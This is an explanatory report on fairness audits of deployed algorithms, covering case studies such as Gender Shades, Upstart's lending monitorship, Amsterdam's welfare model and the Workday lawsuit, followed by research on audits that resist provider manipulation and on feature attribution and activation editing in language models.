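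## What have audits of systems in use found and changed?

An audit of a system in use is useful if it finds real bias and someone then repairs or withdraws the system. The best-documented cases involve face analysis, consumer loans, welfare applications and hiring. What the auditors could find depended largely on their access, which ranged from ordinary queries to a lender's own loan records.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

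A face-analysis service can have a low average error and still fail badly on people who rarely appear in its tests. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two photo collections that researchers used for testing, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a collection, getting 31% of them wrong adds only about 1.6 percentage points to a service's overall error.

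Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, then submitted it to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They needed only black-box access because they already had the right answer for every portrait. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

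All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) used the same portraits to test those versions, as well as services from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had not covered. The table shows the share of darker-skinned women whom each service misclassified.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
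| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison suggests that public exposure prompted the repairs, since the two companies that had not been exposed still made errors at the rates found in the first audit. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, and five companies are a small sample. IBM also only partly fixed its system, and its error rate was still closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

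The improved scores came from the same portraits as the original scores. A company that knows an auditor's benchmark can add similar pictures to its training data and raise its score without improving much elsewhere. Official portraits are posed and well lit, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on blurred security footage. Police use such software to match a face to a name, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex.

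These results describe products from 2017 and 2018. IBM told Congress in 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender. Both decisions followed years of wider controversy, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) that the real-world impact of such audits was still difficult to understand.

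### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US lending platform, approves and prices consumer loans with a machine-learning model that uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, alleged that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

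Relman Colfax could do much more than submit test cases, because it had Upstart's loan data and could train new versions of the model with different inputs and settings. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of its four public reports, found no single input that appeared to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, meaning one that helps to predict repayment solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. But the test checked each input separately, and an opaque machine learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy. Relman Colfax says that its method could not rule this out.

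The monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of white applicants. That was low enough to trigger further investigation under the monitor's rules, which were stricter than the four-fifths rule. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Relman Colfax had to estimate applicants' race, so the true ratios may have been somewhat different.

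Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can defend unequal approval rates by showing that its model serves a legitimate business need, but may still be breaking the law if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. Relman Colfax therefore searched for such an alternative by training many versions of the model and measuring the accuracy and disparity of each. The firm would recommend a version only if it was not meaningfully less accurate and did not create or significantly worsen a substantial disparity for another group.

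Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes one version that would probably have qualified. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart adopt the search procedure instead of that version.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on when a fairer model is accurate enough. Both measured accuracy by cross-validation, in which past loans are divided into portions and the model is tested on each portion after being trained on the others. Relman Colfax calculated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale, and proposed to accept any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same portions and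 tested whether the difference in their errors was statistically significant.

These rules can give opposite results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five portions are 470, 485, 500, 515 and 530, and a fairer model's errors are 474, 488, 504, 520 and 534. The existing model averages 500, with a standard error of about 11, so the fairer model's average of 504 is well within the monitor's range. But the fairer model does worse on every portion by three to five points, so Upstart's test would show a clear loss of accuracy.

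Neither rule measures whether a four-point loss matters to a lender. The monitor's range depends on how much testing has been done. With the 15 or more portions that Upstart uses, it would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although a given loss would cost the lender the same. Upstart's rule has the more serious practical drawback, because its existing model is optimised for this measure of accuracy. Most alternatives will therefore score at least slightly worse, and with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equal accuracy may rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model.

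The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy measured in testing would persist on later loans. It trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative was more accurate on two of five portions. This supports the monitor's view that small losses in testing may not carry over to actual use. But the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and only one quarter of later loans. The monitor had also used data from as late as 2021 to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

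Relman Colfax reports that some other lenders are less strict than Upstart and will accept a fairer model if a standard measure of accuracy falls by no more than 5%. Upstart replied that it depends on capital from lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including disparity tests before every model update, the 0.90 threshold, and limits on inputs that could reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older. Upstart also proposed its own method for finding fairer models, which it said could substantially reduce the approval disparities. The monitor did not validate this method. Upstart planned to use it mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep an older search method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

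### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to correct a biased model before relying on it. Its system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to decide which staff should investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the records in January 2023 and published its analysis in 2025 after working with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

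The city released its code and documentation. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave the reporters totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation.

Smart Check was not an opaque model. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from individual features, so staff could see how each of its 15 features affected a score. None of them explicitly recorded gender or racial background. The original model nevertheless treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently:

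| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Chouldechova's identity predicts this conflict when base rates differ. The figures imply that investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in these data to be worth investigating. Those judgements were partly subjective, so the base rates may have reflected some of the investigators' bias.

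The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (the second row), to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To test the model, the city used it to score applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

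To correct this, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose investigators had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The city could count each marked non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, and do the reverse for Western cases. Each group would then have a weighted total of about 50 marked cases. A model trained on the reweighted cases is less likely to associate nationality with wrongdoing.

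On the test data, the correction almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken, and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register nevertheless listed the bias analysis among the advantages of its planned pilot.

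From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, this time with real investigations. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the system.

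Investigations probably increased because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have fixed this, but that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from the past cases that reweighting had balanced. Chance may also explain some of the reversal, because three months of applications contain a limited number of wrongful flags in each group.

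Being able to read the model did not prevent any of this. Someone inspecting its features could spot a suspicious rule, but could not tell how many blameless people in each group would match it in the next batch of applications. The city needed investigators' findings from the pilot to learn that.

### Mobley v. Workday

A court can order a company to disclose evidence that an auditor could only request. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen job applicants. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success and received some rejections within hours, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Speed alone is weak evidence that an AI model rejected him, because an employer's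 fixed rule, such as a requirement to hold a licence, can reject people just as fast.

Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the standard at this stage is low, but the ruling made class discovery possible, in which the parties must disclose evidence relevant to the whole group.

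No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

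Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data disclosed so far contain no ages, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, three years of litigation have not produced the applicants' ages, which an age audit needs. An auditor might estimate ages from graduation dates, but would have to allow for errors in the estimates.

It is also unclear what counts as the system. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The judge found in 2025 that the alleged use of Workday's AI to score and screen applicants could count as a single policy. Workday now argues that its customers' practices differ too much to be treated as one policy. An audit of one employer's configuration might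 not apply to another's.

Workday also points to the plaintiffs' accounts, which describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison isn't very informative, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare selection rates for all applicants before and after employers switched on a feature. If the impact ratio for applicants over 40 fell from 0.9 to 0.7 at those employers but stayed at 0.9 elsewhere, the feature would be the likely cause.

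Private lawsuits may become more important in the United States because federal agencies have pulled back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, opposed Workday's attempt to dismiss Mobley's case and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which was later deleted (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order also makes a regulator less likely to settle the question that divided Upstart and its monitor.

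### Why some findings led to repairs

Companies fixed their systems most readily when the fix also improved the product by their own measure. For Microsoft, reducing errors on darker-skinned women also made the system more accurate overall. Upstart, by contrast, expected a fairer model to be less accurate, and most of the recommendations it accepted were about how it tests its models. Legal pressure may be necessary when a fix conflicts with a company's interests. Meta, for example, agreed to change its advertising system in a settlement with the US Justice Department.

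Amsterdam was well placed to withdraw its model because it had set its aims in advance and tried the model for three months before deciding whether to adopt it permanently. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

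The cases also differ in how easily auditors could determine the right decision. Buolamwini and Gebru could label the portraits themselves, while Amsterdam had to pay experts to re-examine applications. Researchers who exposed racial bias in a US health-care risk score needed patients' medical records. Upstart had repayment data only for people who received loans, so even a monitor with access to the data could not tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid. New York City's mandatory hiring audits avoid this problem by comparing only selection or scoring rates.

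Withdrawing a biased model does not necessarily make decisions fair. When Amsterdam compared its original model with its caseworkers, it found that the caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It returned to human screening without knowing which would have treated the pilot's applicants more fairly.

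## Can an audit be trusted when the company knows it is being audited?

If a provider recognises an audit, or changes its model afterwards, the result may not represent how the model treats everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. It mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. The provider's motive may not matter much to an auditor, because companies also revise their models for ordinary business reasons, and an earlier audit may not apply to the revised model.

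### Manipulation-proof auditing

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an audit would have to establish for its result to survive a change of model. They assume that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, and that any new model is of the same type and gives the same answers on the audit set. If it gave different answers, the auditor could discover the change by repeating the queries. Let S be the audit set, h* the audited model, H(h*, S) the set of models of that type that agree with h* on S, μ(h) the demographic parity gap of model h, and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

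|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h in H(h*, S).

Even an accurate audit can leave the company free to change how its model treats applicants afterward. Suppose that 800 women apply for a job, the auditor queries a random 400, and the model selects 200 of them. The auditor's estimate of 50% is probably close to the true rate. But if the model type allows any combination of answers, a later model could give the same answers for those 400 women and select any number of the other 400. The selection rate for all 800 could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

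Knowing the type of model can solve the problem. Suppose the auditor knows that the model selects everyone whose test score is above a cut-off, and that there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the cut-off in about ten queries by always querying the middle of the remaining range. Any model with a different cut-off would then contradict one of the provider's earlier answers.

Yan and Zhang describe a procedure that needs as few queries in the worst case as any deterministic procedure can, but computing which queries to make is intractable. Their randomised version is more practical and needs only somewhat more queries. But it requires the auditor to train many models of the provider's type, which takes too much computation if those models are large.

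### Models that can fit anything

Knowing the type of model helps only if the type rules something out. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. The model's answer for one applicant then reveals nothing about its answer for another. They prove that the parity gaps still possible after the audit span a range of width

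2 − (audited share of one group + audited share of the other).

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the range of possible values is 2 wide before the audit starts. If the auditor queries 10 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, the width falls only to 1.8. The width depends on how many people the auditor queries from each group, not on which people, so no strategy for choosing them can beat drawing the same numbers at random. The theorem also applies when the auditor doesn't know the type of model, because they then have to allow for every pattern of answers.

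Less flexible models can be almost as hard to audit. Godinot and colleagues analysed a toy model that memorises its answers for some people out of 1,000 and rejects everyone else. When it could memorise 500 answers, even the best 300 queries barely reduced the width to 1. When it could memorise more than 700, the best 100 queries were no better than 100 random ones.

### How far the gap could drift

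Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap could grow after an audit. Whatever cases the auditor chooses, a provider with a fully flexible model could increase the gap by at least

(N − B)/s_max,

or by zero if B is larger than N. The symbols mean:

- B is the number of cases the auditor checks.
- N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the selected members of the other group.
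- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

Suppose again that a model selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 0.10. N is 50 rejected men plus 40 selected women, or 90. After an audit of 20 cases, the gap could still grow by (90 − 20)/100 = 0.70, to 0.80. To limit the possible growth to 0.05, the auditor would have to check 85 of the 200 applicants.

Because the two groups are equal in size, the best possible audit achieves this bound exactly. But the auditor would have to choose everyone it queries from those 90 people, which requires knowing the model's decisions before the audit. A random sample of 20 would include only about nine of them, and the gap could then grow by about 0.81.

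This is consistent with the theorem that no strategy beats random sampling, because the theorem is about the width of the whole range. If the auditor spends all 20 queries on the 90 people, the gap can rise by 0.70 or fall by 1.10. With a random sample, it can rise by about 0.81 or fall by about 0.99. The range is 1.80 wide either way. A good choice of cases can therefore protect women better while protecting men less, but it cannot narrow the range.

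Auditors also want the audit set to reflect the model's current gap accurately, which makes it harder to limit later changes. Suppose the 20 cases had to include ten men and ten women, and the gap among them had to be within 0.05 of the true gap. Even with the best choice of cases, the model's gap could then grow by about 0.79 instead of 0.70, according to another of Verma and colleagues' formulas.

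### Do real providers fit the worst case?

These bounds assume that the provider has unlimited computing power, has a model that can fit anything, and wants to discriminate as much as the audit allows. In the example, a gap of 0.80 would mean selecting 90 men and 10 women. An employer with such a model would turn away most of its suitable female applicants, and anyone who saw its overall selection rates would notice. The bounds describe what an audit can rule out by itself, but they don't reliably predict what a typical provider will do.

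Experiments with ordinary models are more encouraging. Verma and colleagues used logistic regression and neural networks to look for the most biased model consistent with each audit, and the drift stayed below the theoretical bounds. Choosing cases close to the model's decision boundary also limited the drift more than random sampling did, especially for neural networks. This doesn't contradict the random-sampling theorem, because these models could not fit every pattern. But to choose cases this way, an auditor needs to know how confident the model is about each one, and a provider that returns only yes or no doesn't reveal that.

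Godinot and colleagues measured how much room for change was left after random audits of 10% of three datasets. They tested 500 configurations of four types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees. On the COMPAS data and an income dataset, the configurations that predicted best on new cases left very little room for change. The results were less clear for a dataset of only 395 students. A firm that chooses its model purely for accuracy may therefore end up with one that is fairly easy to audit.

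The firm doesn't have to choose that way, though. For most types of model, the configuration hardest to audit lost less than 1% in accuracy compared with the best one. The experiments covered only fairly small models of tabular data, and the results may be too optimistic for large language models, which can memorise far more. Repeating the audit limits how long any drift can go unnoticed, which is one reason to give a certificate an expiry date.

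### Planned updates

A provider may also tell the auditor about a change in advance. For example, a lender might want to replace a simple model with a neural network because it now has more data, while keeping the parity gap the same. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies when an auditor can help the provider do this. The auditor has a sample of the old model's decisions and knows what class of models the provider wants to move to. A class is weakly auditable if, for any desired precision, the auditor can use a finite sample to find a model in the class whose gap is as close to the old model's gap as the class allows, within that precision. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all such models.

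The answer depends on how flexible the new class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases to which a class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Rules that draw a straight line through two features have a VC dimension of 3, because they can give three people all eight combinations. But if one of the three is a man and two are women, the eight combinations produce only five different parity gaps. For example, selecting everyone and selecting nobody both give a gap of zero.

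Ajarra and Basu therefore define an SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity), which counts only combinations that treat the groups differently and is never larger than the VC dimension. They prove that a class is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and about quadruples when the permitted error is halved. Classes with an infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense.

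Real models have a limited number of weights, so their dimensions are finite, but the sample required for a very large model could still be impractical. Ajarra and Basu tested their method by replacing a logistic regression model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the gap was 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data. A regulator with a tolerance of five points could accept both errors, but one with a tolerance of one point could not accept the COMPAS error.

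The method relies on the provider to describe its plans honestly and then deploy a model the auditor has approved. Cryptographic proofs can show that the deployed model is the approved one.

### Private labelled data

An auditor who suspects that a provider's answers are not genuine needs something to compare them with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this offers no protection if the provider knows what the comparison will be, so a well-known public dataset is a poor choice. They propose that the auditor collect a private set of cases with known correct outcomes, and treat the provider's answers as suspicious if they contain too many errors.

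This works because answers altered to look fair will often be less accurate. The chance of detection depends on τ, the amount of error the auditor tolerates, and δ, the distance between the auditor's own labels and the nearest set of answers that satisfies demographic parity. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women in the auditor's data are suitable for the job. Equal selection rates would then require many errors, so δ is large and the auditor has a good chance of noticing. If men and women are suitable at equal rates, δ is zero, and the chance of detection is also zero in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' analysis.

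Setting τ is difficult because an honest provider's model makes errors too. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, such models were wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task, and a dishonest provider could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit set to 5,000 cases prevented this only for the easiest task, recognising whether a person was smiling. Good models rarely differ on smiles, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. Predicting who will do a job well is much harder, so private labels would probably give less protection there.

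The experiments assume that the provider can recognise every audit query and sees them all before answering. An auditor whose queries are harder to recognise should do better.

### Check cases

An auditor can also include check cases among the queries, for which the genuine answer is already known. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the chance that these will expose false answers. Suppose the provider falsifies m of its n answers and the auditor has included k check cases. Let q be the probability that the provider cannot tell a check case from any other query. The chance that at least one check case comes back altered is

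1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

If 5% of the answers are false and q is 0.8, ten check cases give a 34% chance of detection and fifty give 87%. It takes 74 to reach 95%. Disguising the check cases well also matters, because if q falls to 0.4, fifty give only a 64% chance.

The formula assumes that the auditor knows how the model would have answered honestly. The auditor could find out by submitting the same case through the provider's ordinary public service. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking people to label the cases, but this is weaker evidence. An honest model that is right 90% of the time would disagree with about five of fifty correct labels, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove manipulation.

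### Hiding which cases count

In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had given Japanese regulators a misleadingly clean picture of scam advertising on its platforms. Godinot and colleagues cite this as an example of what can happen when a company can see what a regulator is looking for. Their solution is an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor uses:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
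2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval. This is a form of encryption that lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the parity gap from those answers.

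The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make the procedure easier for providers to accept. Fetching an answer is also fast, and took about 0.12 seconds with a one-gigabyte database.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a provider that falsifies answers to pass an audit. The table gives some of their results for an auditor with 50 check cases.

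| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share | True gap | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 19% | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, sex | 40% | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card default, marital status | 46% | 0.009 | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection nearly doubled in the last three rows and rose by a smaller factor for COMPAS, where it was already high. But the improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. In the ordinary audit, the simulated provider concealed half its gap, which was just enough to pass. In the oblivious audit, it couldn't know which cases would count, so it concealed the whole gap to be safer, which doubled the share of false answers. A provider more willing to risk failing would be harder to catch than these figures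 suggest.

The gaps in the last two rows are almost the same, but the oblivious audit was about five times as likely to detect false answers when the smaller group made up 46% of the data as when it made up 8%. Changing a few decisions is enough to shift a small group's selection rate, so there are fewer false answers to find. For the hate speech data, the auditor would need about 1,200 check cases for an even chance of detection.

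Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set with many people from each group, and an audit set that represents the groups more equally. The candidates should also resemble the people the model is used on, because the provider knows who the candidates are and could treat everyone else differently. An oblivious audit also doesn't prevent the provider from changing the model afterwards.

### Queries that look like ordinary use

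A provider can't single out an audit if its queries look like everyone else's. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations such as hospitals and employers each query a model with their own real cases and pool the results. To protect privacy, each organisation shares only how many people from each group it queried the model about and how many of them received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same parity gap that a single auditor with all the cases would find.

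Pooling is necessary because one organisation's cases can be very unrepresentative. Biswas and colleagues split online comments unevenly among 20 simulated auditors and had a language model judge whether each comment was toxic. In the most uneven split, the middle 90% of the auditors' separate estimates spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2.

Pooling also creates a risk, because an auditor may secretly work for the provider. In a simple version of the scheme, two dishonest auditors out of 22 made a model with a gap of 0.23 appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore have the auditors report in rounds, and give less weight to any auditor whose new reports are inconsistent with its earlier ones. This reduced the average error by up to 78%. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Verdicts on models close to the legal limit were harder to protect,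 since a small error can reverse them. The dishonest auditors in the tests also did not coordinate, which may be an optimistic assumption if they all work for the same provider.

### Tolerating false answers, or looking inside

Another approach is to design an audit that gives the right result even if some answers are false. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the auditor learn how the model's decisions compare for people from different groups, without reconstructing the model. Their guarantee holds as long as each comparison has a less than even chance of being false, though the auditor may need more queries as that chance rises. A provider that consistently falsified the most important comparisons would break this condition. Ajarra and Basu also prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model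 is computationally hard, which addresses the common objection that audits help outsiders copy a model.

An auditor with access to the model's internal workings may be able to spot false answers directly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to tell whether a reported answer was the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. They tested this on 1,500 small classifiers, varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. Access mattered most, especially access to the model's early layers. For estimating the parity gap from genuine answers, queries and computing power mattered more. Auditors should therefore ask for more queries if they trust the provider and more access if they don't.

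## Does seeing inside the model help?

Even when a model's answers are genuine, researchers disagree about how much an auditor gains by seeing inside it. Casper and colleagues argue that an audit can't be rigorous if it relies on queries alone, while Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary.

### The access debate

Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor can prove that a model discriminates by finding cases where it does, but no limited set of queries can prove that it never will. Queries also test the whole product, not the model alone. If a hiring tool has a filter that corrects the model's shortlist, an outsider can't tell whether the model is fair or the filter is hiding the model's bias. When an auditor does find a disparity, queries give little guidance on how to fix it.

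Cen and Alur argue that knowing how a company trains its models can only raise suspicions about the model in use, but that those suspicions may be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's own data scientists later found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the formula could have questioned it earlier. Queries have a practical advantage because the same test works on any type of model, so a regulator doesn't need a new test whenever a provider changes its model's design.

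How much access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question about fairness | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Queries or past decisions, and each person's group |
| Do error rates differ? | The same, plus the true outcomes |
| Would a different name have changed the decision? | Queries |
| Does the model represent an applicant's race internally, and does that affect its decisions? | Weights and activations |
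| Would a fairer model be almost as accurate? | Training data and the means to train new versions |
| Did the provider know about a disparity and ignore it? | Internal tests and documents |

Many discrimination rules concern only the first three questions. Cen and Alur see no clear need for auditors to do more than query the model under New York City's law on hiring tools, because the law regulates outcomes. By contrast, the monitor of Upstart's lending model could not have searched for fairer alternatives without the company's loan data.

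Providers often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the provider's servers without copying the weights, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. That would address much of the objection, but someone would still have to build the software and pay for auditors who can use it.

### Attributing a score to its inputs

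Feature attribution divides a model's score among the inputs that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among cooperating players.

Suppose a lender's model gives 70 points to a reference applicant with a long work history and a northern postcode. Another applicant, with a short work history and a southern postcode, gets 30. SHAP explains the 40-point difference as follows:

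1. Start with the reference applicant and change the work history. The score falls from 70 to 60, a loss of 10. Then change the postcode. The score falls to 30, a loss of 30.
2. Start again, but change the postcode first. The score falls from 70 to 50, a loss of 20. Then change the work history. The score falls to 30, another loss of 20.
3. Average the losses over both orders. Work history accounts for 15 points and postcode for 25, which add up to 40.

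The order matters because this model penalises the two features more heavily together than separately. In practice, the software usually compares an applicant with a sample of others and approximates the average, since 20 features can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways.

Now suppose the auditor adds race to the records. The model doesn't use race, so changing it never changes the score, and its attribution is zero. But suppose 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the south. Among people with long work histories, the postcode penalty then lowers Black applicants' scores by 16 points on average and white applicants' scores by 4, a racial gap of 12 points that the race attribution doesn't reflect.

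Other versions of SHAP can give race a different attribution for the same model. Some fill in a missing feature with values typical of people who share the known ones. If the two groups are equally large, the average score among people with long work histories is 60. Learning that an applicant is Black lowers the expected score to 54, and then learning that the postcode is southern lowers it to 50. If the postcode comes first, it lowers the score to 50 and race adds nothing. Averaging the two orders attributes 3 points of the drop to race, although the model never uses race. An auditor should therefore measure the gap between groups directly, and use attribution to find which features might be causing it.

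*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cautions that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Casper and colleagues note that providers can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. For images, the usual explanation is a map of the pixels that influenced the answer, and these maps can be even less informative. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

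### Removing race and gender from a language model

A language model has no column for race that an auditor could examine. But its activations are long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce bias in hiring decisions. At each layer of the model, their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group.
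2. Take the difference between the averages, rescale it, and treat the result as the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If the white average is 6 and the Black average is 2, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4, as does one at 2.5, so the model can no longer distinguish them along this direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender.

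The researchers found the directions using short, artificial decision scenarios, then tested the edit on 111 real IT résumés with the realistic prompts that had brought out bias. Before the edit, Mistral Small's interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for white ones. With the edit, the gaps in all four open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, which suggests that the directions capture more than names.

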